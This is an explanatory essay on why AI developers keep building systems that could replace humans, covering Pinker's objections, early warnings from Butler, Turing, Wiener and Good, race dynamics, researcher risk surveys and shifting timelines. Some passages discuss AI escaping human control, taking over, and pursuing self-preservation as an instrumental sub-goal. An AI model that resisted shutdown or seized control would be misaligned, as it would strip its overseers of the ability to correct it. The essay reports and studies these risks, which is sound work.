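# Why people build AI that could replace them

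## The puzzle and the ways to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that otherwise take a human mind, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. Almost since the field began in the middle of the twentieth century, people in it have asked whether such systems might one day surpass and replace their makers. Many of the people who ask this today are also building the systems. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), Shermer introduced an episode of his podcast by remarking that some of the people building AI say it could kill everyone. The puzzle is why they keep building it.

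The question mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. These systems work as agents, which means that a user sets a goal and the model carries out the many steps towards it, sometimes working with many other models. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that train them.

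Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, drew attention to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". They say Anthropic and its rivals are racing towards superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. The route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI.

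"Replacement" can mean three things here, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. AI can replace humans at work, as when a firm lays off its programmers and has a model write its code. It can replace them in control over society, as when an army lets a system choose targets too fast for any officer to follow or overrule. And it can replace them in existence, if humans die out and the machines remain. Two public appeals from 2023, both of which Brookings quotes in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, show how easily people mix these meanings. In an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, the Future of Life Institute asked whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and then whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence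 statement about extinction alone.

AI could replace people in one of these senses without replacing them in the others. A person can lose a job and still have a vote, and a species could lose control of its affairs and still live in comfort. The motives also differ. An employer who buys an AI system to do the staff's work wants that replacement, whereas nobody markets AI as a way to cause human extinction.

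### Pinker's challenge

The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the puzzle most sharply in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 essay in the collection *Possible Minds*, although he meant it as a reason not to worry. He discusses two fears. One is that a superintelligent system would try to dominate people, which he argues confuses intelligence with motivation. Human reasoning evolved through natural selection, a competitive process, so it came with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources. An engineered mind need not have that desire. Pinker also thinks intelligence is a collection of skills rather than a single substance that a machine could have without limit. Each skill requires knowledge, which a system can gather only as fast as events in the world unfold.

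Pinker argues that even a machine with a will to power could not gain power alone. It would need people to supply it with processors, electricity and robot bodies, and to give it control of much of the built world. He accepts that one can always imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof, but says the remedy is not to build one.

The other fear concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In one story, a system told to hold the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town to do so. In another, a system asked for paper clips turns the reachable universe into them. Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" because they assume that humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that the AI can rewire brains yet misreads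 a plain request. He adds that over the twentieth century governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, and death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport fell by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. He thinks a society this careful will not suddenly entrust the physical world to an untested machine.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They deny that machines will seize control, because AI systems never passed through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Intelligence without that instinct, they argue, can serve whatever goals people set. They point to elephants, whose females are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance when mates are at stake. Zador and LeCun do accept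 that AI could replace many people at work, citing a prediction that 47 per cent of American jobs may eventually go. They also expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and allow that at the very worst superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command.

Some of this is out of date. In 2019 Pinker described AI as confined to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, which is plainly untrue of the systems of 2026. He remains sceptical about extinction. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he grants that AI's dangers are real and suggests that "doomerism" may do more harm than good. Alexander, a blogger, was unpersuaded, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) he called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which separates AI safety from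 AI doom. He is also the first listed signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Signing it is consistent enough with his scepticism, since one can think a company reckless without thinking that it will end the world.

What has lasted is the challenge to explain the humans. Suppose Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that a machine has no native urge to rule. People could still hand it their work and their decisions, and then the urge would be beside the point. The weight of the case therefore rests on a claim about people, that they would not do anything so foolish. But "humans" covers a great many parties. Those clever enough to build the system and those rash enough to rely on it may be different people, and the handover need not happen on one morning. (Whether testing before release would catch the trouble is a further question.)

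### Four premises

Laid out in full, the reassuring argument needs four premises about replacement, in whichever sense one takes it:

1. The people building AI foresee it.
2. They do not want it.
3. They are able to refrain.
4. It happens only if someone decides that it should.

If all four premises hold, replacement does not happen, because people who see a disaster coming, do not want it and can stop will stop, and nothing will cause it without their knowledge. Anyone who accepts all four can therefore share Pinker's calm. Thinking that replacement may still happen means rejecting at least one premise, and the explanations differ in which one.

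Perhaps the builders do not foresee being replaced. They may think the danger is unlikely or distant, disagree so widely that the warnings cancel out, or know about the danger in the abstract but not act on it. Long-run harms are hard for developers to see.

Perhaps the people who build AI want something else more than they want to avoid being replaced. A developer who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty may accept some chance of catastrophe in exchange. A few people go further and think it would not be a catastrophe if machines replaced humans.

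People may build AI that could replace them because they cannot stop others from building it. A company can shut down its own laboratory but not its rivals', and if it expects them to continue, stopping looks like a sacrifice that achieves nothing. Researchers use formal models of such races to study how much safety each developer gives up to stay ahead.

Another possible answer is that nobody chooses the overall outcome. A bank hands its loan decisions to a model, a ministry its casework, and a newspaper its first drafts. Each has a sensible reason, but together these choices produce a society that no longer needs its people for much.

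The premises simplify the situations they describe. "Foresee" and "want" suit certain outcomes, but the builders are dealing with probabilities. Someone who sees a one in twenty chance of extinction, and expects a splendid future otherwise, can keep building without wanting extinction or having overlooked it. A company is "able to refrain" from its own work, but it may not be able to stop the industry's. The second premise looks weak if replacement means losing work and strong if it means ceasing to exist. The explanations are also compatible, since the same executive can doubt the danger, hope for cures and fear a competitor.

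### A worry as old as the field

The puzzle predates computers. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler proposed that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. He asked who would succeed humans as masters of the earth and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would lose control but survive, becoming to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better as a result.

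In Butler's account, machines don't need a will to power. People fuel them, repair them and build better ones out of self-interest, and every day more people spend their lives doing so. Pinker thinks a power-hungry AI would be helpless without this cooperation. Butler closes with a satirical call for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that human servitude has already begun. This is an early and rather good statement of the view that humans can no longer refrain from building them.

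Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the basic theory of computation, raised the idea on British radio in 1951. He said that a machine that can think might think better than we do. Even if we kept such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote". In a second talk, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and predicted fierce opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Scholars still disagree about how much he was joking.

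Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Pinker's essay honours him for it while rejecting his darker forecasts. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) starts with a program that learned to play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and to that extent it was no longer fully under his control. Wiener warns that machines may act too fast for the people who build them. People may well be able to understand any machine they build, but only long after it has acted, when criticism comes too late to protect anyone. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine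 is trained on war games to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener also saw a contradiction in what the makers want. Slave-owners wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help and wholly obedient, but he held that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. Yet in a passage reposted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he writes that he and his colleagues do not even have the choice of suppressing the new techniques, which "belong to the age."

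The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, expected machines to surpass us and wanted them built. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it is built, and asking it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Science then advances explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good foresaw mass unemployment and overpopulation, and trusted the machines to suggest remedies for both. He wanted only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and thought the result would be worth the price.

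Three years later, Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Such a machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus saw the danger and hoped that the machine itself would show people how to avoid it. Later writers often leave out his condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

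Barrat reports that in 1998, when Good was 82, he wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out there. In it, Good quoted his old opening line and said he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and he called humans lemmings. He had earlier favored building the machines because he thought the hopes outweighed the danger, but he now expected people to build them because competition would keep anyone from stopping.

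### Competition in the language of game theory

Good's later reason can be stated exactly in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two tables of diners in a small restaurant can each talk quietly or loudly. If both talk quietly, everyone hears well enough, and each table rates its evening 3. If only one table talks loudly, its diners hear every word and rate the evening 4, while the quiet table strains to hear and rates it 1. If both talk loudly, everyone goes home hoarse, and each table rates the evening 2.

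Each table does better by being loud, whatever its neighbours do. It gets 4 instead of 3 if they are quiet, and 2 instead of 1 if they are loud. So both tables shout and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying quiet. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Both tables shouting is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If one table lowers its voices while the other keeps shouting, its payoff falls from 2 to 1. Both tables talking quietly is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by speaking up. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as this one is, and it may not survive a change in the payoffs. If the waiter threatens to seat the next noisy table by the kitchen door, tables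 may no longer gain by being loud, and quiet can become the equilibrium.

The noise that one table inflicts on the other is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a woman is also reading alone in the corner. She suffers from the noise of both tables but has no part in their contest, and even a bargain that suits them both may leave her out. Most people whose jobs, political influence or lives are at stake in AI are in her position, because a few companies choose the pace and everyone else bears part of the risk.

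## What AI developers believe about the risk and the timing

The first of the four premises is that the people building AI foresee being replaced. If they don't, there is little to explain, since people often build things whose dangers they fail to see. Several research groups have asked AI researchers about this directly.

### What researchers say when someone asks

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the source of the most often quoted figures. The survey was run mainly from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Respondents publish AI research of every kind, so they are a much wider group than the staff of the frontier developers. To avoid attracting only people worried about AI, the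 team left risk out of the invitation and paid participants. The paper appeared in a journal two years after the survey.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long run, in which they had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance. Most respondents (68 per cent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

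Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, and the wording affected the answers. One group estimated the chance that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 per cent, and 47 per cent of the group put the chance at 10 per cent or more. When the question was limited to the next hundred years, the median was still 5 per cent, but the share answering at least 10 per cent was 41 per cent. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control future AI systems, the median was 10 per cent and the share was 51 per cent. This higher estimate is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Most likely, respondents were making up a number on the spot, and a concrete cause made the outcome easier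 to picture. The questions also combine two kinds of replacement, extinction and disempowerment, and the answers don't show which one respondents had in mind.

Some of the people invited to take the survey criticized it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view, and that few respondents would do a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply.

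Grace answers some of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so sceptics did not quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had the same median estimate, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that the survey drew too many worried people. But it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, and if anything strengthens it, because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same figure as people who had studied it. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting, gave a median of 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI before 2100, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts.

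AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in both October 2025 and June 2026 it described the results as coming soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, from another source, in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39 per cent preferred faster progress. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but a change this large is probably not just noise.

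### Two surveys that seem to disagree

A University College London survey seems to show the opposite. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3 per cent named a threat to human existence. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4 per cent mentioned alignment or control. With answers about superintelligent systems or human disempowerment included, the total is at most a tenth. AI Impacts points out that only 4 per cent of the people invited took part, compared with 15 per cent in its own survey.

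The two results differ because the surveys asked different questions, not because of their response rates. Karanam's team asked people for their biggest worry, while Grace's asked how probable a particular event was. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. When Grace's own respondents rated eleven scenarios, 86 per cent thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

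So the typical AI researcher does not deny the danger, but doesn't think about it much unless asked. Pinker's argument depends on stronger foresight than this, because people are unlikely to give up a project over a risk they think about only when a pollster mentions it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that the risk stays in the background partly because many AI experts are unfamiliar with the ideas behind it. Of 111 AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that an advanced AI would pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running, whatever its final goal. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Field also found that opinion fell into two clusters, with one group seeing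 AI as a controllable tool that we can always turn off and the other expecting it to act as an agent with drives of its own.

Field's survey shows that many experts who dismiss the risk do so without having weighed the arguments for it. Reading more might make them worry, but they may equally have read little because the subject struck them as silly. Part of the correlation between familiarity and concern also comes from the sample, since Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and they know the vocabulary because it is their job.

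LeCun, who expects no machine to seize power, has debated the question for years. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a long-running technology podcast. It compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about what current systems can do, and neither regards human extinction as acceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Across 209 conclusions about existential risk, guests likewise disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts and seldom about values.

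### What the leaders have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statement calls for the risk to be given the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but does not include an estimate of how likely extinction is.

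Some developers have gone further individually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects several such remarks in support of a worldwide halt. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Elon Musk, who now runs the developer xAI, told a meeting of American governors in 2017 that AI is a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Neither gave odds on those occasions, but Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in a podcast interview in October 2023.

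In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic and has not resigned, then wrote publicly that he agreed and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

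The figures in the table measure different things, though people often compare them as if they measured the same one. The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. In that study, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or only a financial loss of $100 billion.

| Who, and when | What the figure refers to | Time limit | Chance | Source |
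|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None | 10–25% | Scher and colleagues |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% | Scher and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Hall |
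| Panel of 272 experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars lost, for each of 18 kinds of risk | 2030 | Over 10% | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |

Hubinger's estimate is by far the most serious of these, because it concerns the death of everyone and has a deadline. Amodei's could cover a collapse that most people survive. Even careful readers lose track of these details. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

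Shendruk's main objection is that the numbers are guesses without data, and that putting a guess in numbers makes it seem scientific. She is right that nobody can calculate a rate from past extinctions by AI. But a guess is still evidence of what the guesser believes, and the first premise is about belief. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 to 25 per cent foresees a catastrophe in the relevant sense, even if they have poor grounds for the figure.

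Taken together, the leaders' statements make it implausible that they failed to notice the risk, though I would not rely on any one of them. Some warnings may be insincere, since a warning can advertise the power of a product. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), describes AI insiders who treat superintelligence both as a Holy Grail and as a "cool doomsday scenario" to scare the rest of us with. But Altman had no such product to sell in February 2015, and it is hard to see what Anthropic gained when an employee announced, in the weeks before its share offering, that its industry might kill everyone.

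### How far away it seemed

People can believe AI is dangerous and still think today's work is harmless if the danger is far enough off, and for most of the field's history it seemed to be. In 2016, AI researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2022 they gave 2060. After ChatGPT's release and a year of rapid progress, researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave 2047, thirteen years earlier than the estimate from little more than a year before.

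These dates also depend on the wording. Some respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their answers pointed to a date 17 years ahead. Others estimated the probability for years the team had chosen, and their answers pointed to a date 34 years ahead. When the team asked about automating every occupation, which should be much the same as automating every task, the date was 2116.

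The belief that advanced AI is far off affects how people set their priorities. Grace's team presented respondents with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI would carry out people's instructions to the letter even where they had meant something else. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most thought it harder than other problems, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, and 42 per cent of Field's sample agreed outright that it is too far away to be worth worrying about.

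Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example of a developer who changed his mind about the timing. His research on neural networks, which he pursued for decades when few others believed in it, underlies today's systems. In 2015, at a gathering described in the New Yorker, he said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also said that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it.

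Hinton's 2015 remark shows that he really did expect a long timeline while he was doing the work. This matters because people tend to tidy up their reasons when they look back on their careers. If there are 55 years left, a new training method is one small step among thousands, and there is plenty of time for somebody to work out how to keep the machines under control. If there are only one or two decades left, the same method looks like one of the last steps. The shorter timeline was enough to change how Hinton saw his research, even if he was no more cautious and cared no more about humanity than before.

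Developers in 2026 could still believe that AGI was decades away, as some experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May of that year. The institute set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all their desk work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected them to agree in 2050.

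The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives much earlier dates but has revised them considerably. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence, both during 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent.

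Forecasts then moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in the spring Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human programmers instead, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. Then the evaluator METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely thanks to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now inferred. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now thought AI able to replace a company's entire human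 research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that by November Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and notes that many people remain sceptical. Klainerman, one of the sceptics, argues that current systems improve towards goals that people set for them, and that nobody has shown how this process would, without human direction, produce new concepts like those that took physics from Newton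 to Einstein. He expects the major advances in AI to remain human work for the foreseeable future.

When a group moves its dates years later and then back again within twelve months, its latest dates are hard to trust. The swings are at least as strong a reason not to take comfort in a distant date, since it may move closer. Some recent advances have also come surprisingly early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI at most a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

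The distant forecasts therefore explain much of how the field developed, but much less about frontier developers today. Altman said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and his company kept building. If people had kept working mainly because the date seemed far off, we would expect many to have stopped as it drew near, but only a few have.

### Who joins and who stays

Beliefs about risk inside AI companies depend partly on who chooses to work there. Suppose that half of a hundred graduates put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other half put it at 20, for an average of 11. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second take jobs at AI companies, the average inside the companies is 5.6 per cent, about half the average among all the graduates, although nobody has changed their mind. The average also falls a little when somebody like Coxon resigns, and new recruits then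 find that a slightly larger share of their colleagues think the worriers exaggerate.

Selection of this kind can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event on AI risk at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience almost the same question about extinction that Grace's team had asked AI researchers. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. People who fear extinction are more likely to attend a talk about it, and people who don't fear it are probably somewhat more likely to want a job in AI.

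There is little direct evidence, however, that people's views of the risk shape their careers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, but someone can be optimistic about AI's potential and think it dangerous for that reason. If views of the risk strongly shaped careers, one might expect industry researchers to worry less than academics, but the surveys show little sign of this. AI Impacts found median estimates of at least 5 per cent in both groups, and Karanam found that the same small share of each named existential risk. Field's industry respondents, who numbered fewer than twenty, agreed slightly more than the academics that people overstate catastrophic risks. These surveys can't rule out selection into AI research as a whole, because they don't include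 people who stayed out of the field.

Worry about AI can also draw people into developing it. Someone who thinks alignment is the most urgent problem has good reason to work where the most capable models are, as Hubinger does at Anthropic. Amodei's risk estimate of 10 to 25 per cent is well above the median among AI researchers at large. Both men have put numbers on the risk themselves, so each must think something outweighs it if he carries on.

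## Why long-run harm is hard to foresee and to act on

A developer can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent without knowing what would cause it or which of this year's decisions would make it more likely. Knowledge that vague is hard to act on. People who introduced earlier technologies had the same trouble. Some were excellent chemists and engineers whose products worked as intended but also did great harm for decades.

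### Merton's five sources

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an essay on why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody planned. He named five sources of such results. One is ignorance. Some facts are unavailable, and since finding things out takes time that people need for other purposes, it can be sensible to act on partial knowledge. Another is error, by which Merton often meant the habit of assuming that whatever worked last time will work again.

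Merton called another source of unforeseen consequences the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the intended result so badly that he never considers the others. Basic values can have the same effect, because a person who acts out of duty may think the consequences are irrelevant. Merton's example was ascetic religion, whose followers grew rich by working hard and living frugally, and then became less frugal because they were rich. Lastly, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and Merton thought that socialists who spread this prediction helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had predicted.

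More information would correct ignorance and some errors. It would help much less when people overlook a harm because of their interests or values, since they may already have the information but not consider it. An AI executive with a model to release next month could miss a distant harm in this way, and so could one who regards faster science as a moral duty.

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added the element of time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his reasoning. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are and be able to change the technology. A new technology is easy to change because little else depends on it, but people can't yet know its effects, which come from millions of people using it. *The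 pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are plain, changing the technology is slow and expensive, because the other technologies, businesses and habits that have grown up around it must change too.

David Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted smog. Seventy years later the smog was well known, but whole cities depended on driving, so changes were much harder to make.

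Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy replies that such flexibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a developer must estimate how bad the mistakes will be, which takes the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Croy also points out that knowledge is a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could have said about cars. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less absolute, because there is usually a period when people know something about a technology's effects and can still change some of them.

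In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two would be worthwhile. If he is right, the period when slowing down is useful has begun, but it may be short, because he believes AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026.

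### Leaded petrol, a known poison

While working for General Motors, the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed two products that governments later banned. In December 1921 his team in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a rattle caused by fuel burning at the wrong moment. This allowed carmakers to build more powerful engines.

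People had known since Roman times that lead is poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded petrol was on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* recounts that one of the service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for the data. The Surgeon General then asked the chemical company DuPont, General Motors' partner, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley answered that they had given the question very serious thought but had no experimental data, and sales began in February 1923.

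General Motors did pay the federal Bureau of Mines to carry out a study. The company first asked the bureau not to issue progress reports to the press, and in June 1924 it obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which the companies had just set up to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve the manuscripts. The bureau agreed, which allowed Ethyl to block publication of government research on its own product.

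In late October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead began to hallucinate and convulse. Five of the 49 died within days and 35 others fell severely ill. Workers had already died at plants in Dayton and at DuPont's works, where staff spoke of the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters, though about a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. He was risking his own health, so what Merton called interest seems a better explanation than simple cynicism.

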